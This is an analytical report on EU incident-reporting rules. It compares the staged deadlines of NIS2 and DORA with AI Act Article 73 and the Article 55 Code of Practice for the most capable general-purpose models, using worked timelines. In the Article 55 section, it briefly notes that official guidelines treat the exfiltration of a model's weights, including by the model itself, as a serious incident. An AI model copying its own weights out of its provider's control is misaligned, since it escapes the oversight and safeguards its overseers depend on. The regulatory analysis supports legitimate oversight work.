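# Staged incident reporting in NIS2 and DORA as a model for reporting AI incidents in the EU

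## NIS2 and DORA: reporting cyber incidents in stages, 2022 to 2026

Incident reporting is a firm's legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong in its operations. Two EU laws of December 2022 set the current pattern for reporting computer failures and cyberattacks. The NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms. Both use staged reporting, in which the firm sends a short notice within hours, a fuller report within days and a final one about a month later. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own reporting duties, which are structured differently, and the cyber laws are the obvious comparison. Supervisors have already published figures on the first year of DORA reports.

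### What a notification is for

An authority that learns of an incident can help the firm that reported it and warn other firms that use the same software or supplier. As a supervisor, it can check whether the firm is handling the incident properly and whether it had neglected its defences. Once the cause is known, the authority can share the lesson with the rest of the sector.

These uses require information at different times. A warning is most useful in the first hours of an outage, when the firm knows least and its technicians may not know whether the cause is an attack or a failed disk. If the law set a single deadline, authorities would receive either early guesses or accurate reports that came too late to warn other firms.

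The preamble to NIS2, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022), gives much the same reasoning. Recital 101 describes a balance between swift reporting, which limits the spread of an incident and lets the firm seek help, and in-depth reporting, which yields lessons. Recital 102 adds that writing reports takes staff time during an emergency, so member states must ensure that the first two steps do not divert resources from handling the incident.

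Earlier EU law required a single notification. The first NIS Directive, of 2016, required operators of essential services to report incidents "without undue delay" but set no deadline in hours. Data protection law gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, although the company may supply details later.

### NIS2: from early warning to final report

NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on network and information systems. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or if it has caused or could cause others considerable material or non-material damage.

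The words "capable of" extend reporting to incidents that have not yet caused harm. If an intruder in a water company's control system could have stopped the pumps, the company has a significant incident to report, even if every pump is still working. The company has to judge this from a first assessment, which under recital 101 should consider the importance of the affected systems to the service, the severity of the threat, the weaknesses the attacker is exploiting and the company's experience of similar cases. The directive sets no numerical thresholds for "severe" or "considerable". The Commission had to supply more precise tests by October 2024 for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital firms. Elsewhere, much of the interpretation is left to the organisation and its national authority.

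An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some cases, another competent authority. It must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could have effects across borders. Both points help identify who else is in danger, because an attacker may be pursuing similar targets and a cross-border effect means the CSIRT has foreign counterparts to alert. Otherwise, the warning needs only enough information to make the authority aware of the incident and let the organisation ask for help. ILR, the Luxembourg regulator, accepts an early warning even when the organisation cannot yet define the impact and the incident may prove not to be significant.

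The second step is the incident notification, due within 72 hours of when the organisation became aware of the incident, not of when it sent the early warning. The organisation updates the early warning, gives a first assessment of severity and impact, and adds any indicators of compromise it has found. These are technical traces, such as file names or network addresses, that other defenders can use to search for the same intruder. The CSIRT or authority may then request an intermediate status report.

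The organisation must submit a final report within one month of submitting the incident notification. The report describes the incident in detail, including the likely threat or root cause, the measures taken and still under way, and any cross-border impact. If the incident is still ongoing when the final report is due, the organisation submits a progress report instead, then submits the final report within one month of handling the incident.

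NIS2 also introduced a duty for the CSIRT or authority to respond to the organisation that reports an incident, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, points out. It must respond without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. The response includes initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on how to limit the damage. The CSIRT must also provide further technical support on request. A firm under attack therefore has a reason to report early besides the threat of a fine.

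The directive is more cautious in addressing organisations' fear of incriminating themselves. The mere act of notifying may not increase an organisation's liability, but the organisation can still face sanctions for having left its systems open. Failing to notify a significant incident is riskier, because this counts as a serious infringement when authorities decide on enforcement against essential entities, the more important of the two classes of organisation under NIS2.

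NIS2 does not require organisations to report near misses, which it defines as events that could have compromised data or services but were prevented or did not materialise. Article 30 lets organisations report near misses, cyber threats and lesser incidents voluntarily, even if NIS2 does not otherwise apply to them. Leaving criminal investigations aside, a voluntary report cannot create obligations that the sender would not otherwise have had. Authorities may deal with mandatory reports first, and busy CSIRTs probably will.

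### DORA: numbers in place of adjectives

Financial firms report incidents under DORA instead of NIS2. Article 4 of NIS2 lets a sector law apply instead if its reporting requirements are at least equivalent in effect and NIS2 authorities get immediate access to the notifications. The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in the preamble to DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Reporting thresholds and categories varied widely between countries, and one financial firm could hold banking, investment and payment licences from different authorities. A directive like NIS2 needs a national law in each member state, which leaves room for variation, whereas a regulation like DORA applies directly. DORA's requirements were also stricter. The legislators therefore made DORA *lex specialis*, a special law that prevails over the general one. Firms report to their financial supervisor,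 which passes the details on to the European supervisors and, where applicable, to the CSIRTs and other authorities under NIS2.

Under DORA, a major incident related to information and communication technology (ICT) triggers reporting. Article 18 classifies incidents by the clients, counterparts and transactions affected, reputational damage, duration and downtime, geographical spread, data loss, how critical the affected services are, and economic impact. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) turns these criteria into a test with numerical thresholds.

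An incident counts as major only if it has affected a critical service and meets at least two of the thresholds for the other criteria. An incident meets the client threshold if it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service or more than 100,000 clients. The second figure is meant for large firms, where an incident can affect many people without reaching 10% of clients. Other thresholds are downtime of over two hours for a service that supports a critical function, a total duration of over 24 hours, an impact in two or more member states, and costs above EUR 100,000. Media coverage is enough to meet the reputation threshold.

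Only a successful malicious intrusion into a firm's systems that may lead to data losses makes an incident major without a second threshold. This comes closest to the "capable of causing" test in NIS2, since most of the other thresholds measure effects an incident has already had on clients, markets or the firm's accounts. A firm must also treat smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. The smallest firms are exempt from this rule.

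A separate act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), sets the deadlines. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), for banking, insurance and securities markets, wrote the draft and received 109 responses to their consultation. In that draft, the periods for the second and third reports ran from the classification of the incident. The ESAs changed this so that each period runs from the previous report. They also relaxed the weekend rule and cut the number of data fields, but kept the time limits for the first notice.

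| Step | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours from awareness of the significant incident | 4 hours from classification as major, and no later than 24 hours from awareness of the incident |
| Second report | 72 hours from awareness of the significant incident | 72 hours from submission of the initial notification |
| Updates | On request | Without undue delay, and in any case on recovery |
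| Final report | One month from submission of the incident notification | One month from the intermediate report or its latest update |
| Authority's reply | Where possible within 24 hours | Acknowledgement of receipt; feedback where feasible |

The initial notification describes the incident, the criteria that made it major, the member states affected and how the firm discovered it. The intermediate report is due even if nothing has changed. It covers the business processes and infrastructure affected, the techniques of any attacker, and temporary measures for recovery. Firms do not have to give root causes, costs or the date of resolution until the final report.

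### One outage by the clock

Staff at a hypothetical bank notice at 09:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 that customers cannot make payments. Payments are a critical service, so the outage meets one threshold for a major incident when it passes two hours, soon after 11:00. Shortly before 13:00 the bank establishes that the failure has affected 140,000 clients, which meets a second threshold, and at 13:00 it classifies the incident as major.

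Four hours from classification is 17:00 on Monday, and 24 hours from awareness is 09:00 on Tuesday. The earlier limit applies, so the initial notification is due by 17:00 on Monday. If the bank files then, the intermediate report is due by 17:00 on Thursday 8 October. Filing earlier brings that deadline forward, so a notification filed at 14:00 on Monday would make the intermediate report due by 14:00 on Thursday. If service returns on Thursday morning and the bank includes the recovery in that afternoon's intermediate report, with no later update, the final report falls due on Sunday 8 November. The weekend rule moves that deadline to noon on Monday 9 November.

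Oddly, classifying an incident later can give a bank more time to report it. A bank that classifies the same outage at 08:00 on Tuesday, 23 hours after noticing it, has one hour left to report, because the 24-hour limit still applies. A bank that classifies it at 10:00 comes under the rule for late classification and has four hours, until 14:00. This rule is sensible for an incident that starts small and grows, but it sets no deadline for classification itself. To catch a bank that delays on purpose, a supervisor has to rely on the general duty in Article 17 of DORA to have procedures for classifying incidents.

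If an electricity company recognises at 09:00 on Monday that an incident is significant, its early warning under NIS2 is due at 09:00 on Tuesday and its incident notification at 09:00 on Thursday. If it does not recognise this until 13:00, it can argue that both periods start then, since NIS2 counts from awareness of the *significant* incident. The bank cannot make that argument about its 24 hours, which run from awareness of the incident, even if it has not yet classified the incident as major.

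Under DORA, financial firms whose deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday may file by noon on the next working day, whereas Article 23 of NIS2 has no weekend rule. Banks, central counterparties, trading venues and financial firms that count as essential or important under NIS2 get the DORA extension only for the final report. Supervisors can withdraw it from other significant firms for the first two reports. A financial firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell its supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why.

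DORA has no separate category for near misses, but a financial firm may voluntarily report a significant cyber threat, stating which criteria the threat would have met if it had materialised. Firms get less in return for reporting than they do under NIS2. The supervisor must acknowledge receipt and "may, where feasible" offer feedback, and DORA's chapter on incident reporting has no counterpart to the NIS2 clause on liability.

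### How the rules have worked

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, and the ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers the first year. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents, an average of 282 a month and 0.18 per firm. More than 60% were in banking and another 16% in payments, where firms had been reporting major payment incidents under an older law since 2018. Only 10% of incidents were cybersecurity-related, while 51% involved system failures. Third parties, such as outside technology suppliers, were the source of 29%.

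The total counts only incidents with a final report by 5 February 2026. About 15% of the major incidents that firms notified in 2025 had no final report by then. Some of these reports might not have been due, because the incident happened in December or was still running. Others were apparently overdue, since the ESAs announced that in 2026 they would help national supervisors identify overdue cases and follow up with the firms. There is no public figure for how many initial notifications met the four-hour limit, the most demanding deadline.

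The quality of the reports was also uneven. The ESAs accepted about 93% of submissions after basic checks, because a full set of automated checks was not yet in place. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. Firms reported zero costs for almost 40% of incidents and left the cost field empty for 15%. The ESAs suspect errors, since staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost. One firm applied the classification criteria differently from its peers for a long time, which raised the total for its whole sector. A new IT tool with automated validation was due in 2026.

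Almost 60% of the major incidents had little or no effect on clients, with fewer than 1,000 clients affected. The ESAs attribute this to quick detection and containment. It may also mean that the thresholds capture many events of little consequence, and it is impossible to distinguish between the two explanations from the published figures.

The system is good at revealing shared causes. A third of the incidents (1,056) had a cross-border impact, and about 8% of all incidents affected more than ten countries. On 27 February 2025 a storage component failed in TARGET, the central banks' settlement system, and stopped large-value payments for about ten hours. Every firm for which this was a major incident had to report it separately, which produced a spike in the monthly count. The duplication burdens firms, but here it showed supervisors how far a single hardware fault had reached. Where many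 firms depend on one technology supplier, the rules allow the supplier, under certain conditions, to file a single aggregated report for all of them.

The record for NIS2 is much thinner, chiefly because many member states were late in writing the directive into national law. The deadline was 17 October 2024. In November 2024 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states, and in May 2025 it sent 19 of them a formal warning, the last step before court. For much of 2025, whether an energy company had to send a 24-hour warning therefore depended on which member state it was in.

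Belgium was among the few member states that had transposed NIS2 on time. In *More attacks, more reporting* (2026), the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium counted 635 incident notifications in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. It attributes the rise partly to stricter duties under NIS2 and DORA and partly to better detection and a real increase in attacks, but doesn't say how much each contributed. ENISA's EU-wide statistics have the same problem. CERT.at (2026), the Austrian response team, complained that they leave open whether member states differ systematically in how they report, and had heard that one mid-sized country receives rather few reports. In CERT.at's own data under the first NIS Directive, voluntary reports showed a much higher rate of malicious activity than mandatory ones, so an authority that read only the mandatory reports would have had a distorted picture of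 the attackers.

Legislators have nonetheless reused the model's first two steps in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, from routers to software. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, since 11 September 2026 a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Both go to a CSIRT and to ENISA through one reporting platform, which is narrower in scope than the single-entry point that the Commission has proposed for several laws. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. If it were due on a fixed date instead, the authorities could receive a detailed account of a flaw that attackers are already using before users had any means of protecting themselves.

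## Article 73 of the AI Act: deadlines set by the kind of harm, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act's duty to report incidents comes from product safety law. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The provider develops the system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and the deployer uses it in its work. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it gave providers much the same role as manufacturers, who must monitor the products they have sold and tell the authorities when one does serious damage. The proposal gave providers 15 days to report.

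### A rule borrowed from medical devices

Article 73 of the AI Act is evidently modelled on Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. A device manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious deterioration in health, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained only the 15-day limit. Legislators added the shorter ones during negotiations, so Article 73 now has the same three limits. Its rules on incomplete first reports and on preserving evidence also follow the device regulation almost word for word. In 2023 the European Parliament asked for a 72-hour limit, the same as for personal data breaches, but the final Act did not include it.

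The AI Act omits three parts of the reporting regime in medical device law. In device law, a serious incident includes one that "might have led" to death or serious harm. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same words, but the final Act does not. Device manufacturers must also report an incident when they are unsure whether it is reportable, and Article 73 has no such rule. Finally, device manufacturers must report a significant rise in minor incidents, but Article 73 does not require this of AI providers. That rule would have suited AI systems, which can repeat a small error across thousands of decisions.

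### Four harms and three deadlines

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The deadline for reporting it depends on the harm.

| Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days from awareness |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness |
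| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days from awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days from awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from awareness |
| Any of these harms, if it is also a widespread infringement | 2 days from awareness |

A wrecked substation must be reported sooner than a death. This looks odd, but the device regulation has the same order, because it reserves the two-day limit for dangers that may reach many people at once. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The last row of the table follows the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, which treats a widespread infringement as reportable only if it is also a serious incident.

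The draft guidance interprets "irreversible" narrowly. Its examples include contaminated soil, financial records that can't be reconstructed, and a power substation that would take years to replace. If an AI system blacked out a region for a day but left the equipment intact, the disruption would probably not qualify, though any resulting death or serious injury might. The same blackout would clearly be a significant incident under NIS2.

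The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. To meet the deadline, it may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files.

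Providers often cannot see what happens at a customer's site, so Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

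The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which under EU market surveillance law can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. For a breach of fundamental rights, it informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

### Compared with the cyber model

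NIS2 and DORA require an incident to be reported in stages, each with its own deadline. Article 73 instead ranks harms by how soon they must be reported, and each incident normally produces one report. Providers may file an incomplete report first, which resembles staged reporting, but the Act sets no date for the complete version. The draft guidance comes slightly closer to staged reporting for infrastructure, where a provider that cannot tell after two days whether the damage is irreversible should file an initial report anyway.

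A 15-day limit is too long for warning others, but a market surveillance authority needs reasonably firm evidence to decide whether a product may stay on sale. A CSIRT has a different role, which is to help the victim of an attack.

Article 73 of the AI Act also applies only once harm has occurred, whereas NIS2 extends to incidents merely "capable of causing" it. If a hospital notices that its AI system has been recommending lethal doses, and a nurse has caught every one, Article 73 does not apply. The OECD, whose terms the draft guidance cites, would call this a hazard, not an incident. The authorities might still find out, because Article 20 separately requires a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to investigate and inform them. But that duty has no deadline in days, and it covers a risk in the product, while a near miss may reveal only a weakness in how people use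 it.

Causation is the hardest difference to reconcile. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, although for a death it need only suspect a link. Under the draft guidance, the test is whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction. Indirect effects count, such as when a system's wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

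Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a scan in March and the patient dies in November. Somebody has to go back to the scan, notice the error and judge whether earlier treatment would have helped, and the provider may have no access to the patient's records. The 10-day limit runs from awareness of the serious incident, but the death counts as one only if the system contributed to it, and the draft guidance does not define awareness. The guidance also excludes harm due to users' unexpected errors, which gives a provider an argument for blaming the doctor. A bank whose payments have stopped knows within minutes that it has an incident, and under DORA it can leave the root cause to the final report, whereas under Article 73 the provider has to consider the cause at the start.

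### When another law already requires a report

Article 73(9) is meant to prevent double reporting. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, if the *provider* is subject to other EU law with equivalent reporting duties. Under the AI Act, such a provider has to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. A similar rule in Article 73(10) covers medical devices.

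The Commission's draft guidance treats NIS2, DORA and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, which covers operators of essential services, as equivalent in this sense. An AI system that manages a power grid or water supply would come under Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights. One of the draft's examples is a system that cuts power first to low-income areas because it uses a stand-in for household income. The same limit would apply to AI systems that financial firms under DORA use for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

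The draft's reasoning about infrastructure is based on the sector in which the system is used, but Article 73(9) refers to the provider, which may not belong to that sector. For example, an electricity distributor might buy a load-balancing system from a small software firm that is not covered by NIS2, CER or any similar law. The system then sends faulty commands and destroys a substation that will take years to replace. The distributor must send its CSIRT an early warning within 24 hours. The Act's wording also requires the software firm to report within two days, because no other law obliges the firm to report, but the draft's sector-based reading would exempt it. The authority responsible for the product might then never learn of the fault, even if a dozen other grids run the same software.

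The draft guidance also contradicts itself on this case. In paragraph 18, a provider learns that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 and that the provider's AI system caused it. If the disruption is irreversible, the incident "should also be considered a serious incident" under the AI Act. Paragraph 17 reaches the same result when the provider itself has reported under NIS2, even though Article 73(9) would exempt many such providers from reporting the incident again.

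A lawyer could try to reconcile the passages by separating what counts as a serious incident from what a provider must report. Classifying an incident as serious would then have little effect, since the investigation and the authority's seven-day deadline both follow from the report. Paragraph 18 fits the wording of Article 73(9) better when the vendor is outside NIS2. The Commission has said it will specify later how the laws interact.

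It is doubtful that the reporting duties in NIS2 and DORA are equivalent to those in Article 73. NIS2 and DORA cover compromised data and disrupted services, but an AI system can injure someone while its servers run normally. It is not clear that either would require a report in that case.

### A credit-scoring system that fails and then proves to discriminate

Suppose a bank builds its own credit-scoring system, making it both provider and deployer, and puts it into service in January 2028, after the postponed high-risk duties for such systems have begun to apply. At 09:00 on Monday 6 March the system stops working and the bank can no longer process loan applications. By noon the outage has lasted more than two hours and affected over 10% of the service's clients. The bank, which treats lending as a critical service, classifies this as a major ICT-related incident and has until 16:00 to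 send the first DORA notice. It owes no report under the AI Act, because a few hours without loan decisions cause none of the harms in Article 3(49).

On Monday 20 March, staff reviewing the system's logs find that it uses postcodes and has been rejecting nearly everyone from certain neighbourhoods where most residents belong to ethnic minorities. The draft guidance lists a nearly identical case as one that a financial firm must still report. The causal link is clear because the score decided the loans, so the bank must report immediately, and by Tuesday 4 April at the latest. If the system has done the same to applicants in three or more member states, this is probably a widespread infringement, and the latest date becomes Wednesday 22 March.

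Both reports will normally go to the bank's financial supervisor, because Article 74(6) generally makes that supervisor the market surveillance authority for AI systems that banks use in their financial services. The supervisor could receive two sets of reports on the same system, with different forms and deadlines.

The second report is also much harder to write. To be aware of an infringement, the bank has to conclude that it has probably broken the law. NIS2 provides that notifying does not in itself increase liability, but Article 73 has no such provision. The draft guidance would limit the duty to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". This threshold does not appear in the Act, and a bank reluctant to report could argue that its infringement falls below it.

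The bank was right to restore the service quickly on 6 March, and it had no serious incident to report that day. But if its engineers retrained the model or overwrote the logs during the repair, they may have destroyed the evidence of discrimination before anyone knew to look for it. Because the system is software, the bank can keep an exact copy of the failed version and its records before repairing the live one, which it could not do with a broken machine.

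### What the 2026 amendments changed

The example is set in 2028 because the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. The postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties for those systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

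The amending regulation did not change the text of Article 73 or its original start date of 2 August 2026, so the reporting duty formally already applies. But it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Presumably, then, nobody has to file an Article 73 report until December 2027, although the regulation does not state this explicitly. The deployer's duty under Article 26(5) is also postponed.

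Many systems will remain outside Article 73 for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that launches its scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may never have to report under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Machinery now follows its own product law, and the Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect Article 73.

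A new Article 75(1a) changes who receives some reports. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, now also supervises many systems that these providers build on their own models, and systems integrated into very large online platforms. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office, within the same time limits. An AI laboratory that sold a recruitment tool based on its own model would report there, while an independent firm that built a similar tool on the same model would normally report to a national authority. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in critical infrastructure, among other areas.

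The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be where the harm occurred. If an American company with a representative in Ireland reports an incident that happened in Spain, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not require it to inform the Spanish one.

The Act required the Commission to issue final guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission missed that date and took comments on its draft until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. The delay has done little harm so far because the high-risk duties were postponed, but the contradiction over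 NIS2 remains unresolved.

### The single-entry point

A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission presented in November 2025, would create a single-entry point for incident reports, an EU portal run by ENISA. In *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, Taylor Wessing lists the regimes affected as NIS2, DORA, data protection law, the CER Directive, the eIDAS rules on electronic identification and the Cyber Resilience Act. A firm would file once, and the portal would pass the information to each authority entitled to it. The law firm Kennedys notes in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the triggers and deadlines in NIS2 would stay the same. A firm would still have to work out which incidents to report under which law, and by when.

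The portal would not take AI Act reports, and the Commission does not seem to have explained why. One likely reason is that the laws on the list mainly concern security incidents and data breaches, while Article 73 deals with harm from a product and involves different authorities. In practice, the authorities can overlap, as in Luxembourg, where the regulator ILR supervises most NIS2 sectors and is also a market surveillance authority for AI. In comments that the Council of the EU circulated in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), ILR asked for the AI Act to be included.

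The trade association DIGITALEUROPE called for the same in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), asking for one portal that also covers the AI Act, a single reporting template and an end to fragmented timelines. With one portal and one template, the bank with the faulty scoring system could enter its details once. Common deadlines would be harder to achieve, because either Article 73 could no longer set deadlines by the kind of harm or the cyber laws could no longer require reports in stages.

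In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the EU portal itself in *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). The six states argued that firms trust their national CSIRTs and get help during an attack by reporting to them. They said most firms operate in one or a few member states, so a portal built for cross-border cases would complicate reporting for them. It would also gather sensitive information about weaknesses across 27 countries in one place, where a successful attack or an outage could have serious consequences. The six proposed that ENISA instead run a public website that explains the rules and links to national forms, without collecting reports. They also wanted the EU to align deadlines, templates and definitions first.

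The security objection would apply equally to AI reports that describe exploitable flaws. The argument from trust is weaker for AI reports, because market surveillance authorities are not emergency services and few AI providers have dealt with these authorities before.

The objections largely prevailed among the member states. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the position replaces the EU portal with an entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point. The position also contains provisions to harmonise notification and handle cross-border incidents. The European Parliament has yet to settle its own position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Before the October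 agreement, CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, had the impression that Parliament was inclined to keep the EU portal.

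## Article 55 and the Code of Practice: reports on the most capable models, 2024 to 2026

Article 73 will not apply until the high-risk rules do, but the AI Act's other reporting duty already applies. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for such models. Legislators added these rules during negotiations, and they have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

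The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the EU's reporting procedure for these models said they assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be affected. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The AI Office can discuss each incident at length with a dozen companies, but with many more it would need automated checks like those the ESAs were still building for DORA.

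### A duty with no number of days

Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Like the first NIS Directive, Article 55 sets no deadline in days or hours, and the specific deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

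The trigger is also unclear. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) refers to AI *systems*, whereas Article 55 regulates *models*. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. If a software firm builds a medical chatbot on an AI laboratory's model and the chatbot harms a patient, the system that failed belongs to the software firm. The definition does not settle whether the laboratory also has a serious incident to report. It also does not mention theft, so the theft of a model might not count as a serious incident until someone used the copy to do harm.

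Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office counts as a serious incident any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose *model* that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards.

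The legal basis for adding breaches is weak. The guidelines derive it from the provider's separate duties to assess systemic risks and protect the model, rather than from the definition of a serious incident. They are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that did not report a theft could argue that none of the listed harms had occurred.

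The Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Providers could therefore have to report an accident during internal testing, whereas Article 73 covers only systems already on the market. A provider could object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The question matters in practice because at least one of the 2026 incidents began in an internal test.

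### What providers must look for and report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for providers of the most capable models. Commitment 9 of that chapter sets out a procedure for reporting "without undue delay" (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues).

Harm from a model often occurs in someone else's product, so signatories must look for it in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider the Code's methods for monitoring models after release. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that these include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. Signatories must also tell users and downstream firms about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

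The Code lists nine items of information. The first seven belong in the initial report:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates
2. the harm and the people affected
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do
7. anything the provider recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed
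9. patterns found in monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

Providers report what they know and record what is missing. Even so, the initial report resembles the 72-hour notification under NIS2 more than the 24-hour early warning, because it has to cover the chain of events. As under DORA, providers can give the root cause in a later report.

### First deadlines from Article 73, later stages from the cyber laws

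The Code sets the same deadlines for the initial report as Article 73 does for critical infrastructure (two days), deaths (10 days) and the other listed harms (15 days). It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and omits Article 73's two-day deadline for widespread infringements. It also allows delay in "exceptional circumstances", without defining them. The Code specifies that harm to health includes mental harm, which is a concern with chatbots.

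Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March 2027 after following the medical chatbot's advice, and a newspaper covers the death on 10 March without naming the model. If the laboratory first learns on 20 March that the chatbot runs on its model, its report is due by 30 March, 29 days after the death. This rule is fair to a company that cannot inspect its customers' products, but it also gives the company a reason to avoid asking about incidents. The monitoring duty is the main safeguard against that.

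A provider must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The reporting deadlines still run from when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement, and the Code does not specify whether such a suspicion counts as awareness.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a single death could require two reports. If the chatbot is a high-risk system, the software firm would report to a national authority under Article 73, and the laboratory would report to the AI Office. The European Commission left Article 55 out of its draft guidance on Article 73. Latham & Watkins advises companies subject to both duties to align their reporting processes.

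After the initial report, the Code follows the cyber incident model of intermediate and final reports. The provider must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report covering all nine items within 60 days of resolving it. If similar incidents follow within the reporting period, the provider may include them in its reports on the first incident. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

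If a laboratory discovers on 1 February 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model, its initial report is due by 6 February. If it files that day, intermediate reports are due by 6 March and 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. Under NIS2, a company that recognised a significant incident on 1 February would have to submit an early warning by 2 February and an incident notification by 4 February. If it also finished handling the incident on 20 April, its final report would be due by 20 May.

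An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Nobody can take back stolen model weights, so a provider could declare a theft resolved while the thieves still had the model. The provider decides this itself, although the AI Office could question the decision.

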